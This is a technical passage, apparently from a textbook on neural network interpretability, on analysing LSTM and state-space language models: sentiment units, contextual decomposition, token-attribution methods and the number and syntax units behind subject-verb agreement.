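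The program then searches the corpus for other stretches of text, of any length, during which the same units stay on. It ranks them by how many of the selected units they share. When two stretches tie, it ranks the one with fewer other units on higher, and it also takes length into account. The user sees the top 50 matches and can colour the words by part of speech or another label to see what the matches have in common.

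Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, trained on the Penn Treebank. When they selected "a very marked improvement", the matches were all noun phrases, many starting with different words. Selecting text that began with "has invited" returned verb phrases.

The fifty best matches from a large corpus can look more consistent than the rest of the corpus, so Strobelt and colleagues also computed the set of active units for every noun and verb phrase in a labelled part of it. When they plotted these sets in two dimensions, the noun phrases and verb phrases formed largely separate groups. They report no accuracy for this separation. Some of the separation may come from individual words, because noun phrases often begin with "the" or "a" and verb phrases do not.

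The selection rule selects only units with high values. At a positive threshold, LSTMVis would not select a unit that drops to −0.9 for the whole of every noun phrase, even though that unit would track noun phrases perfectly. Training determines the sign of a unit largely by chance, so the rule can miss units that are just as informative as the ones it finds.

Strobelt and colleagues rarely found a single unit they could interpret in their text and biological models, apart from units for quotation marks, brackets and commas. Single units were easier to interpret in an LSTM trained on the chords of pop and rock songs, where some switched on at the start of a common progression and off when it resolved. So units may be easiest to interpret when the data has a few rigid patterns with clear beginnings and ends.

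### The sentiment unit

A unit described in 2017 seemed to break this rule because it followed sentiment, which is much less rigid than a bracket. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews (38 billion bytes of text) without sentiment labels. The model predicts one byte at a time, which for English is usually one character. It is a single-layer multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units. In this LSTM variant, the current character affects how the previous state enters the update.

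To see what the model had learned, they ran it on many labelled reviews, took the cell state after the last character of each and applied tanh to every value. They then trained a probe on these values to predict whether a review was positive or negative. The probe used an L1 penalty, which grows with the size of each weight and so pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. The trained probe relied on surprisingly few units, and one stood out.

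On IMDB film reviews, the final values of this unit formed two well-separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit represents almost all the information about sentiment that the model retains.

This description covers only one unit, the smallest part of the state that an analyst can read, but it applies to the text of a whole review. A detailed view of the model can therefore cover a long span of text.

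The change in the unit's value at a single word can be misleading when viewed alone. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a post about the same model, follows the unit through the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film". The value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no sentiment. If an analyst attributed each change to the word where it happened, the end of the sentence would seem more negative than "lost". The unit may be responding late to "lost", after the rest of the sentence has made that word's meaning clear.

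Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit's value at +1 or −1 at every step while the model generated new reviews. The paper prints five random samples for each setting. The +1 samples are mostly enthusiastic and the −1 samples are mostly complaints, but some of the −1 samples also contain praise, such as "Great little item". Radford and colleagues suggest this may reflect the training data, which has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

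The experiment goes beyond correlation because it changes the unit itself, but it has no numerical result. A better version would have had people rate a few hundred samples without knowing the unit's setting, and compared those ratings with ratings of samples made by fixing a randomly chosen unit. It would also help to know the effect of smaller changes, since the unit's value rises and falls in real text rather than staying at an extreme for a whole review.

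### Correlation, sufficiency and necessity

The claim that a unit "represents sentiment" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence. It can mean that the unit's value correlates with the sentiment of the text (correlation), that changing this unit alone is enough to change the sentiment of the output (sufficiency), or that the model can't handle sentiment without it (necessity).

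Radford and colleagues show convincingly that a single unit correlates with sentiment, and they offer some evidence that it is sufficient. They also state that this unit holds almost all the information about sentiment, which suggests that it is necessary too. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this claim in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. Using the published weights of the same language model, they trained one classifier on all the units, one on all but the sentiment unit, and one on the sentiment unit alone.

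| Test data | All units | Without the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Short film reviews | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB film reviews | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points. On the Treebank, a collection of labelled sentences from film reviews, accuracy rose by about one sentence in 900. That gain is too small to mean much, although Donnelly and Roegiest say that the unit appears to hinder performance there.

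Another 1,000 classifiers were trained for the Treebank, each on 100 units chosen at random. Most did better than the classifier that used only the sentiment unit. Sentiment is therefore spread widely over the state, and one unit happens to represent it unusually clearly.

Radford and colleagues' comparison could not have revealed this. The gap between 92.30% and 92.88% measures how much the other units add to the sentiment unit, not how much they hold without it. If the other units hold the same information as the sentiment unit, adding them won't improve accuracy, but they can still predict sentiment when that unit is removed. In the IMDB row of the table, the sentiment unit and the rest of the state each get within a point of the full accuracy.

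However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the inputs to their classifiers. It remained in the language model, where it could influence the other units through the gates and candidates throughout the review. This influence might partly explain why the other 4,095 units contain so much information about sentiment. The experiment shows that a classifier does not need the unit, but not whether the language model does.

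To settle that, someone would have to hold the unit at zero or at its average value while the model processes text, and measure how much the model's prediction error rises on the text that follows. The error should rise most at words that express an opinion. Neither paper reports this experiment. The evidence for the quotation cell is even weaker, because Karpathy and colleagues neither changed nor removed it and so showed only a correlation.

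Donnelly and Roegiest give some evidence that the sentiment unit was not a fluke. When they retrained the language model from scratch, they found a similar unit with positive and negative reversed. An analyst can expect to find such a unit in another trained copy of the model, but not necessarily in the same place or with the same sign.

They also tested how well the final state describes a whole review by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test text. On the Treebank sentences, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, about as good as guessing. One extra word had almost no effect on the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten extra words reduced accuracy there to 50.30%. A classifier that used the average cell state over the whole text was affected much less, with an accuracy of 89.13% on the Treebank with "Wonderful" added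 and 89.73% on IMDB with the ten words added.

This weakens the idea that the state at the end of a text stores a judgment of the whole text. A person might also change their mind about some reviews that ended in "Wonderful", but probably not about nearly half of them. Radford and colleagues had already found weaker results on long documents and suspected that the model focused on the last few sentences. The test used all 4,096 units, so it doesn't show how much the sentiment unit's value changed, but that unit's final value comes from the same pass through the text.

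### Are readable units more important?

Researchers notice the units they can interpret, and it is tempting to assume that these do most of the work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption in image classifiers. They measured how strongly each unit favoured one class of image:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and b is its average activity over all other classes. A unit with an average of 0.6 for cats and 0.2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that is active only for cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

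They then set units to zero one at a time in the running network and measured how much the test loss rose. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none.

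The result does not transfer directly to the quotation cell or the sentiment unit, because the networks tested were not recurrent and the study measured selectivity for classes rather than for features of the input, such as being inside a quotation. Morcos and colleagues say their findings may not extend to feature selectivity, which they did not measure.

Removing one unit at a time can also understate how much the units matter, as the clocks illustrate. If several units carry the same information, removing any one of them does little damage, even if removing the whole group would make the network fail. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) criticizes the method for this reason and cites a study that repeated the experiment. The study confirmed the result for single units, but selectivity appeared beneficial when it removed many units together.

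Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem by penalising selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts their finding that networks did not need selective units to perform well, and that learning such units sometimes made performance worse. This is stronger evidence than removing units from a finished network, because a network that learns without selective units can find another solution. A comparable experiment on a language model could penalise any single unit for predicting sentiment and see whether the model's perplexity rose.

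If a property is spread over many units, an analyst can look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of units, instead of a single unit. A single unit is a direction with all its weight on that unit. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one direction captures most of the information about sentiment in a range of large language models, which use attention and are not LSTMs. The evidence includes interventions on the direction as well as correlations.

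Radford and colleagues offer a possible reason why LSTMs have readable units. The gates multiply the cell state coordinate by coordinate, so the model can most easily protect a piece of information from being overwritten by storing it in its own coordinate. Gated DeltaNet has no separate gate for each entry of its matrix state, so there is less reason to expect single entries to be readable.

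## Dividing an LSTM's output among words and phrases

A readable unit links one number in the state to a property of the text, but it doesn't show which words led to a particular prediction. The per-word factors behind RNNVis assign credit to words, but they work badly when meaning depends on how words combine. "Not" and "bad" both sound negative, while "not bad" is mildly positive. A method that scores each word separately must either give the phrase a negative total or give one of the words a positive score.

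*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) proposed contextual decomposition, which scores a phrase of any length as a unit. The method splits the LSTM's hidden state h into a part p that comes from the phrase the user picks and a remainder r, so that h = p + r. It splits the cell state in the same way and carries both parts through every update to the end of the text. Multiplying the final p by the output weights for a class gives the phrase's contribution to that class's score. The method works on a trained LSTM without changing it.

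### Splitting gates and products

The difficulty lies in the nonlinear functions. Besides the terms for the previous state and the current token, each gate contains a learned constant, the intercept (often called a bias). With the state split in two, the input gate becomes

i(t) = σ(Wᵢ p(t−1) + Wᵢ r(t−1) + Vᵢ x(t) + bᵢ)

A sigmoid takes the sum of four terms, and the method has to divide its output among them. One way is to add the terms one at a time and record how much the output changes at each step. The changes depend on the order, so Murdoch and colleagues average each term's change over the possible orders. This is the idea behind the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

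Suppose tanh receives two terms, 2 and −3.

| Order | Share of 2 | Share of −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 first | tanh(2) = 0.96 | tanh(−1) − tanh(2) = −1.73 |
| −3 first | tanh(−1) − tanh(−3) = 0.23 | tanh(−3) = −1.00 |
| Average | 0.60 | −1.36 |

The average shares add up to the actual output, tanh(−1), which is about −0.76. A share can lie outside the range of tanh because it is a change in the output, which can fall from nearly 1 to nearly −1.

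The LSTM then multiplies gates by other values, and these products mix the phrase with the rest of the text. Take a unit whose input gate is 0.6, of which 0.4 comes from the phrase and 0.2 from the rest. Its candidate is 0.5, made up of 0.8 from the phrase and −0.3 from the rest. The product, 0.30, has four pieces:

| | Candidate, phrase (0.8) | Candidate, rest (−0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, phrase (0.4) | 0.32 | −0.12 |
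| Gate, rest (0.2) | 0.16 | −0.06 |

Murdoch and colleagues assign only the 0.32 to the phrase and the other three pieces to the remainder. They also assign the product of a phrase term and an intercept to the phrase, but the product of two intercepts to the remainder. They multiply both parts by the whole output gate, so words outside the phrase can still scale the phrase's score.

The two parts always add up to the real state, but as with the per-word factors, this does not show that the method credited the right words.

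### Phrases that disagree with their context

Murdoch and colleagues tested the method on two sentiment classifiers. The first, an LSTM with 168 units trained on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, reached 87.2% accuracy. The second, trained on 560,000 Yelp reviews, had an error rate of 4.6%. For Yelp, they computed scores only for texts of at most 40 words.

They first compared the scores of single words with the weights in a logistic regression, a simpler classifier that gives each word a fixed weight. They then searched the Treebank for reviews in which a phrase of the opposite sentiment made up one to two thirds of the review. The Treebank has human labels for phrases as well as whole reviews, so they could check whether positive phrases in negative reviews scored higher than negative phrases in positive ones. The last column below shows the gap between the two sets of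 scores, where 1 means complete separation.

| Method | Correlation with word weights, film reviews | Correlation with word weights, Yelp | Separation of opposing phrases, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Leave one out | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Murdoch and Szlam's word scores | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

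Leave-one-out replaces a word's vector with zeros and records how the output changes. The two gradient methods use how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word vectors. On single words, contextual decomposition was only slightly ahead of integrated gradients in film reviews, and it was behind Murdoch and Szlam's scores on Yelp. It was clearly ahead on long phrases. Integrated gradients gave a negative score to 87% of the positive phrases.

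In the phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The other methods rated "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative, apparently because the word's score included the effect of the surrounding text.

Murdoch and colleagues measured the effect of combining a negation word with the phrase it negates. They subtracted the scores of the two parts from the score of the whole phrase. If "not" scored −0.4, "bad" −1.0 and "not bad" +0.5, this interaction would be +1.9. They computed it for phrases of fewer than ten words from the Treebank's training set. Phrases like "isn't a bad film" had strongly positive interactions and phrases like "isn't very interesting" strongly negative ones, with a clear gap between the groups. With leave one out, the groups overlapped around zero. The other methods in the comparison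 add up word scores, so they produce no interaction.

All these tests compare the scores with human judgments or a simpler classifier, not with the LSTM's behaviour. This LSTM may treat "favorite" as negative after "used to be". If so, the rival methods describe it correctly, and contextual decomposition only matches what a person would expect. The LSTM's high accuracy makes it likely that it handles many such phrases sensibly, but not that it does so by combining a positive part with a negative one.

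### Building a tree of phrases

A sentence of 20 words contains 210 continuous phrases, too many to inspect. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) selects some of them automatically and arranges them in a tree. Its method, agglomerative contextual decomposition, scores every word and starts from the highest-scoring ones. It extends each selected phrase by one neighbouring word and ranks the longer phrases by how much the extra word changes the score. It then adds the top-ranked phrases to the tree and repeats until it has used every word.

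In their illustration, "very" joins "good" to make a strongly positive phrase, and "not" then turns the whole phrase negative. The tree can also show where a mistake occurs. In one film review, an LSTM correctly treated "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The score became wrongly positive only when the two phrases joined, which a list of word scores would not have shown.

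Eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning class tested the trees by looking at explanations of two models and picking the more accurate model. For sentiment, the weaker model was a copy of the stronger one with a quarter of its weights shuffled, which cut accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question showed two reviews, and each model had classified one of them correctly, so the students could not just pick the model that got the example right.

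On film reviews, the students did better than chance only with the trees or plain contextual decomposition. They did better with either of these than with integrated gradients or occlusion, which removes part of the input, but Singh and colleagues report a significant advantage over those two methods only for the trees. Results with the trees and with plain contextual decomposition did not differ significantly, so the test doesn't show that arranging phrases in a tree helps people judge a text model.

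The students also ranked the four kinds of explanation by how much they increased their trust in a model. The trees ranked significantly higher than the others on film reviews. But in this part the students saw explanations only of correct predictions by the better model, so the ranking does not show whether the trees would also make people trust bad predictions.

### Predictions that come from no word

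*Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) adapted the method to a two-layer LSTM language model with 650 units per layer, trained on Wikipedia. In this version, the analyst can choose which products count towards a phrase. The analyst can also focus on the intercepts instead of any words, to measure what the model would predict by default.

The test uses sentences such as "The boys near the car greet", in which the verb must agree with the first noun, not the second. The table shows how often the model scored the correct verb form higher than the incorrect one. The last three columns use only part of the model's output score.

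| Subject, second noun | Full model | Subject only | Intercepts only | Subject without intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 72.7% |
| Singular, plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Plural, singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Plural, plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |

The intercepts alone almost always favour a singular verb. A plural subject provides enough evidence to override this, while a singular subject contributes less because the model already favours the singular. Jumelet and colleagues call this default reasoning. The default doesn't simply follow frequency in the training text, where the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common as the singular ones.

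The same model had a masculine default for pronouns. In sentences with a man and a woman, such as "The father likes the woman, because", it gave "he" a higher probability than "she" in 58.6% of cases, compared with only 1.2% when both nouns referred to women. When the nouns were job titles, "he" had the higher probability in 84.6% of sentences even if both jobs were stereotypically female. Part of the default comes from the output layer, where the intercept is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". This difference alone multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by about five. The default matches the training text, in which "he" was nearly four times as common.

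A method that divides the whole output among the words would have to credit the model's default preference for a singular verb to some of them. It might credit "the" or "near", for example, even though the model would have favored a singular verb without either word.

### Do LSTMs learn short phrases first?

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, used the interactions to study how phrases form. For two groups of words, A and B, they compared the phrase part of the hidden state for both groups together with the sum of the separate parts:

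interdependence = ‖p(A and B) − p(A) − p(B)‖ / ‖p(A and B)‖

The bars denote a vector's length. If p(A) = (1, 0), p(B) = (0, 1) and the joint part is (1, 2), the difference is (0, 1) and the interdependence is 1/√5, or about 0.45. A value of zero means that the joint part equals the sum of p(A) and p(B).

In English text, words close together had higher interdependence. Saphra and Lopez therefore compared pairs at the same distance in the sentence, and found that interdependence generally fell as the words were further apart in the grammatical tree. In the tree for "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one step from "questions" but four from "the". The finding suggests that a trained LSTM combines words partly according to grammar, but does not show the order in which it learned to do so.

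To study how an LSTM learns, the researchers made an artificial language of random symbols with one rule, that an opening symbol predicts a closing symbol a fixed number of steps later, as "either" predicts "or". In one version of the training text, the sequences between the two symbols also appeared often elsewhere, so the LSTM could learn them separately. In the other version, those sequences appeared only between the two symbols.

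The LSTM trained on familiar sequences learned to predict the closing symbol faster than the one trained on unfamiliar sequences, but it failed when the test put random sequences between the symbols. The other LSTM could still predict the closing symbol. Contextual decomposition helped to explain the failure. Even in the LSTM that failed, the opening symbol's own contribution favoured the closing symbol, and did so earlier in training than in the other LSTM. But the LSTM that failed also had much higher interdependence between the opening symbol and the sequence after it. Saphra and Lopez conclude that it built the long rule on top of the short sequences it had already learned.

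They also point out that the LSTM could learn faster without composition, because a familiar sequence produces smaller errors during training, and these interfere less with learning the rule. The interdependence result is therefore the main evidence for their account. They also made the short sequences common, so the experiment is a better test of whether an LSTM builds on familiar phrases than of whether it would learn short phrases first in ordinary text.

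### How much depends on the rules

Every result above depends on a choice about interactions. For the earlier product of 0.30, Murdoch and colleagues' rule gives the phrase 0.32. Jumelet and colleagues also credit the phrase when its candidate passes through a gate that other words control, because the words after a subject help determine when its grammatical number should affect the output. This raises the phrase's share by 0.16, to 0.48. Counting every piece that involves the phrase gives it 0.36.

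For a single product, each rule's score matches the result of a different experiment. Keeping only the phrase's contributions gives 0.32. Removing them lowers the product from 0.30 to −0.06, a drop of 0.36. Removing them from the candidate but leaving the gate unchanged lowers it by 0.48. The rules therefore need not contradict each other, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

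The results also depend on how intercepts are treated. Murdoch and colleagues always add the intercept first because this improved their results, though they don't say by what measure. If 2 were the intercept in the tanh example, its share would rise from 0.60 to 0.96. Jumelet and colleagues used this rule at first, but switched to averaging over all orders after their paper had been reviewed, and they report both sets of figures. For a singular subject and a singular second noun, the accuracy of the subject without intercepts was 14.8% under the old rule and 72.7% under the new one.

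They reply that their conclusions did not change, and the basic asymmetry does hold under both rules, since the intercepts alone favour singular verbs and plural subjects override them. But they also write that without the intercepts, the model strongly prefers plural verbs. The old figures support this, but under the new rule the subject's contribution still favours the correct singular verb more often than not.

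Singh and colleagues changed the rules too, because the originals worked poorly on large image networks. They divide an intercept between the phrase and the remainder in proportion to the size of each part, and report that this made little difference for their sentiment model. The choice of rules also matters for methods other than contextual decomposition. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) compares rules for sending credit backwards through an LSTM's multiplications and finds that one consistently outperforms the others.

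Another objection is that the averaging makes a term's share depend on the terms beside it. The term 2 gets a share of 0.60 next to −3, but only 0.48 next to +3. The phrase's score therefore depends on the rest of the text even if every product is divided strictly. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) proposes replacing the surrounding words with samples from a language model and averaging over them. This reduces the dependence on one context but makes the score depend on the language model's probabilities for the replacements.

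In Saphra and Lopez's model, the two parts added up to the real output scores with a relative error below 0.00001. They note that the method could still have divided credit incorrectly between a phrase and its interactions, and their measure of interdependence relies on that division. A better check would be to intervene on the network as a given rule implies, for example by removing a phrase's contribution from the candidate but not the gate, and compare the effect with the score.

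### Token contributions in Mamba

Mamba's state update is easier to divide because it has no tanh between tokens. With the values of A, B and C fixed for a given text, the contribution of token j to the state's output at a later token i is

C(i) A(i) A(i−1) … A(j+1) B(j) x(j)

If every A is 0.9 and B and C are 1, an input of 2 contributes 0.9³ × 2, or about 1.46, three tokens later. Earlier work used these products as a hidden form of attention, but each channel (one coordinate of the layer's input) has its own attention map. A Mamba-1 model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of 1,024 channels, or about 49,000 maps. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) combines the channels into one contribution vector for each pair of tokens in each layer, and the length of this vector can serve as a score.

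One nonlinear step remains, because Mamba mixes each token with a few preceding tokens and applies SiLU, the function x · σ(x), to the sum before it reaches the state. LaTIM instead applies SiLU to each token's piece separately and adds the results. For pieces of 2 and −3, this gives 1.62, while applying SiLU to their sum, −1, gives the true value of −0.27. LaTIM's shares therefore don't add up exactly, unlike those of contextual decomposition.

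Pitorro and Treviso removed SiLU from a Mamba-2 model and trained it further, which made the decomposition exact and barely affected translation quality. The score maps matched word alignments between German and English about equally well in both models, with an error rate of 0.46 for the exact version and 0.47 for the original. They take this as a sign that the approximation does little harm, but the alignment test might be too coarse to detect the harm.

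On a task where small models had to copy 50 tokens, LaTIM's best version had an average precision of 0.86 on Mamba-2, compared with 0.49 for the hidden attention maps. In translation, its error rate for the smaller Mamba-1 model was 0.46, compared with 0.84 for hidden attention. But these translation figures come from each method's best layer, and finding that layer requires knowing the correct alignments. With all layers combined, LaTIM's error rate was 0.68, while a method that sends credit backwards through the model had an error rate of 0.50.

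LaTIM also has a version of the interaction problem, because it treats A, B and C as given even though they depend on the tokens. If a later token erases earlier information by making A small, the earlier token's contribution shrinks, but LaTIM doesn't attribute the erasure to the later token.

*DeltaTrace* (2026) extends this kind of attribution to Gated DeltaNet and does give credit to the gates. It compares a text with a reference input and passes the difference in output backwards through the memory to the values, keys and gates. Within each layer it divides the change twice, once using the original activations and once using the reference ones, and averages the results. Suppose a gate rises from 0.5 to 1 while the value it multiplies rises from 2 to 4. The product rises by 3, and the gate's share is 2 if the value changes first but 1 if the gate does. Averaging gives the gate and the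 value 1.5 each. Contextual decomposition similarly averages over the order of terms inside tanh.

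## How one LSTM keeps track of a sentence's subject

Attribution scores can show that "boy" raised the score of "greets" in "The boy near the cars greets", but not where the LSTM kept the subject's number while it read the words in between. Researchers have studied this with the agreement task, the test that Jumelet and colleagues used. In this example, a language model should give "greets" a higher probability than "greet" after reading "cars". "Cars" is an attractor, a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. A model that matched every verb to the nearest noun would fail on this sentence, although it would do well on most English text.

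In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) introduced the task as a test for neural networks. They took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and trained an LSTM with 50 units to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in only 0.83% of cases. But a network that saw only the common nouns in each sentence was wrong in just 4.2%, so most cases require very little grammar. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the LSTM's error rate rose to about 6% and the noun-only network's to 46.4%.

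Linzen and colleagues also tested LSTMs trained only to predict the next word. Their own model did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, and a far larger one from Google made errors on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. The researchers concluded that next-word prediction does not teach a network enough about agreement.

### The language model

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, reached a different conclusion with a more carefully tuned LSTM. It has two layers of 650 units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and they trained and validated it on a sample of about 90 million tokens from Wikipedia. On Linzen's sentences, it did much better than Google's model and almost as well as the LSTM trained specifically to predict verb number.

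A model might get "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" right because it has learned that dogs, not neighbourhoods, bark. To rule this out, Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words in their test sentences with random words of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The average accuracy of their five best English LSTMs was 81.0% on the original sentences and 74.1% on the nonsense ones. LSTMs given only five words at a time scored 70.2% and 58.2%. However, the English test had only 41 original sentences, each with nine nonsense versions.

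Gulordava and colleagues published the model, and several teams, including Jumelet and colleagues, then took it apart.

### Removing one unit at a time

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) wrote seven types of sentence that differ in what separates the subject from the verb. The simplest has nothing in between ("the boy greets the guy"). Others insert adverbs, a name ("near Pat"), a second noun ("near the car"), or a second noun and an adverb. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns, drawing the words from small pools.

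They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the tests. Two units stood out. The table gives accuracy for some conditions, and a dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Between subject and verb | Subject, second noun | Intact LSTM | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Singular | 100% | – | – |
| Nothing | Plural | 100% | – | – |
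| "near the car" | Singular, singular | 99.2% | – | – |
| "near the cars" | Singular, plural | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| "near the car" | Plural, singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| "near the cars" | Plural, plural | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| "near the car kindly" | Plural, singular | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |

Removing unit 988 lowered accuracy only when the subject was singular, and removing unit 776 only when it was plural, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the singular and plural units. Removing no other unit consistently reduced accuracy to about chance in the difficult conditions. Both units are in the second layer, which feeds directly into the output.

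If the damaged LSTM simply followed the last noun, it would get every sentence with an attractor wrong. Its accuracy is near 50%, so something besides the last noun must still favour the correct verb in about half of these sentences. An accuracy at this level does not mean that the LSTM guesses at random.

The intact LSTM was also less accurate with singular subjects than with plural ones when an attractor followed. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that it falls back on the plural verb form, which is more common in English because it is also the infinitive. This explanation is doubtful, since Jumelet and colleagues found that the same LSTM favours singular verbs by default.

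### One sentence, word by word

To work as a memory for number, a unit has to store the number at the subject, keep it while the LSTM reads the attractor, and release it just before the verb. Here is how the singular unit could do this, with invented values close to the ideal:

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "boy" | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| "near" | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
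| "the" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −1.1 |
| "cars" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −1.1 |

At "boy", the forget gate clears the cell's old value, and the open input gate lets the new one in. At "cars", the candidate has the opposite sign, but the closed input gate keeps it out of the cell. The output gate then opens, and the unit's value in the hidden state becomes tanh(−1.1), or about −0.8. If the output weights are −1 for "greets" and +1 for "greet", the unit adds 0.8 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 0.8 from the score of "greet". This multiplies the odds of "greets" over "greet" by e^1.6, or about five.

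Lakretz and colleagues plotted the real gates and cell states, averaged over the sentences in each condition, and both number units largely followed this pattern. The main difference from their ideal is that the input gate does not close completely at the word after the subject, which is why the table has 0.4 there. They speculate that this delay in closing helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

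The gates also explain why each ablation affects only one kind of subject. When the subject is plural, the input gate of the singular unit stays nearly closed and the cell stays almost empty, so setting the unit to zero changes very little. The unit is strongly negative after "boy" but near zero after "boys", so a value near zero indicates a plural subject. Setting the unit to zero after a singular subject therefore makes it look roughly as it would after a plural one.

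### A syntax unit and its connections

The gates of the number units have to open and close at the right words, so Lakretz and colleagues searched for units that could control them. They labelled each word in a set of generated sentences with its syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at that point. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Depth tends to rise with position in the sentence, so they sampled words to remove this correlation.

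They then trained a regression model to predict depth from all the hidden-state units. It explained 85% of the variation on new sentences, and a few units had unusually large weights. Ablating these units together lowered accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun more than ablating random sets of the same size did. However, for plural subjects before a singular noun, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

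One of them, unit 1150, behaved very regularly. Its cell state rose from the subject to the verb and fell sharply afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. The unit seems to mark that the verb has yet to arrive, rather than track depth, which changes several times between a subject and its verb. The depth probe helped find the unit, but this interpretation came from plotting its cell state.

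The weights between the units suggest how unit 1150 influences the two number units. It has exceptionally large positive weights to their forget gates and exceptionally large negative weights to their input gates. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which helps the number units keep their stored values. When it turns negative at the end of the dependency, it pushes the gates the other way.

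The circuit is plausible, but Lakretz and colleagues inferred it from the weights and report ablating the syntax units only as a group. A direct test would be to set the connections from unit 1150 to the number units to zero and check whether "cars" then overwrites the number of "boy".

### A second code that follows the latest noun

Removing either number unit barely changed accuracy when the verb came directly after the subject or after a short adverb phrase such as "most probably", so other units must carry the subject's number in these easy sentences. But with "openly and deliberately" in between, removing the unit for the subject's number lowered accuracy to about 80%. To find out how the other units carry number, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from the cell states of all units except the two number units. They trained it on the state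 at the subject and tested it at every other word, using only sentences with an attractor.

They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random plural-subject sentence above a random singular-subject one, so 0.5 is chance. The score stayed fairly high up to the second "the" and then fell to about zero at the second noun. A score near zero means the classifier was almost always wrong, so it still had number information, but about the wrong noun. These units represent the number of the latest noun, whether or not it is the subject. Classifiers trained on either of the number units kept a high score throughout.

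Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. Ablating all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences more than ablating random sets of ten did. No single short-range unit is essential, so they could not find the short-range code by searching one unit at a time, as they had found the long-range code.

### Where errors start

Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the number units almost always held the correct number even when the LSTM chose the wrong verb. They suspect that interference from the short-range units causes these errors. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) had earlier located the problem elsewhere in the same LSTM.

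Researchers trained probes to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural from each layer's hidden state, cell state and three gates. They then tested the probes separately on sentences where the LSTM chose the right verb and sentences where it chose the wrong one. Probes on the second layer's cell state averaged 91% accuracy when the LSTM was right and 65% when it was wrong.

Some difference between the groups is unsurprising, because the sentences were grouped by whether the LSTM chose the right verb. To see when the difference arises, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe for each position between the subject and the verb and tested each probe at all the other positions. In the sentences the LSTM got wrong, the probes' accuracy was already lower at the subject and the next word, before any attractor, and it fell below chance after the attractor. In the other sentences,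 the attractor caused only a slight dip.

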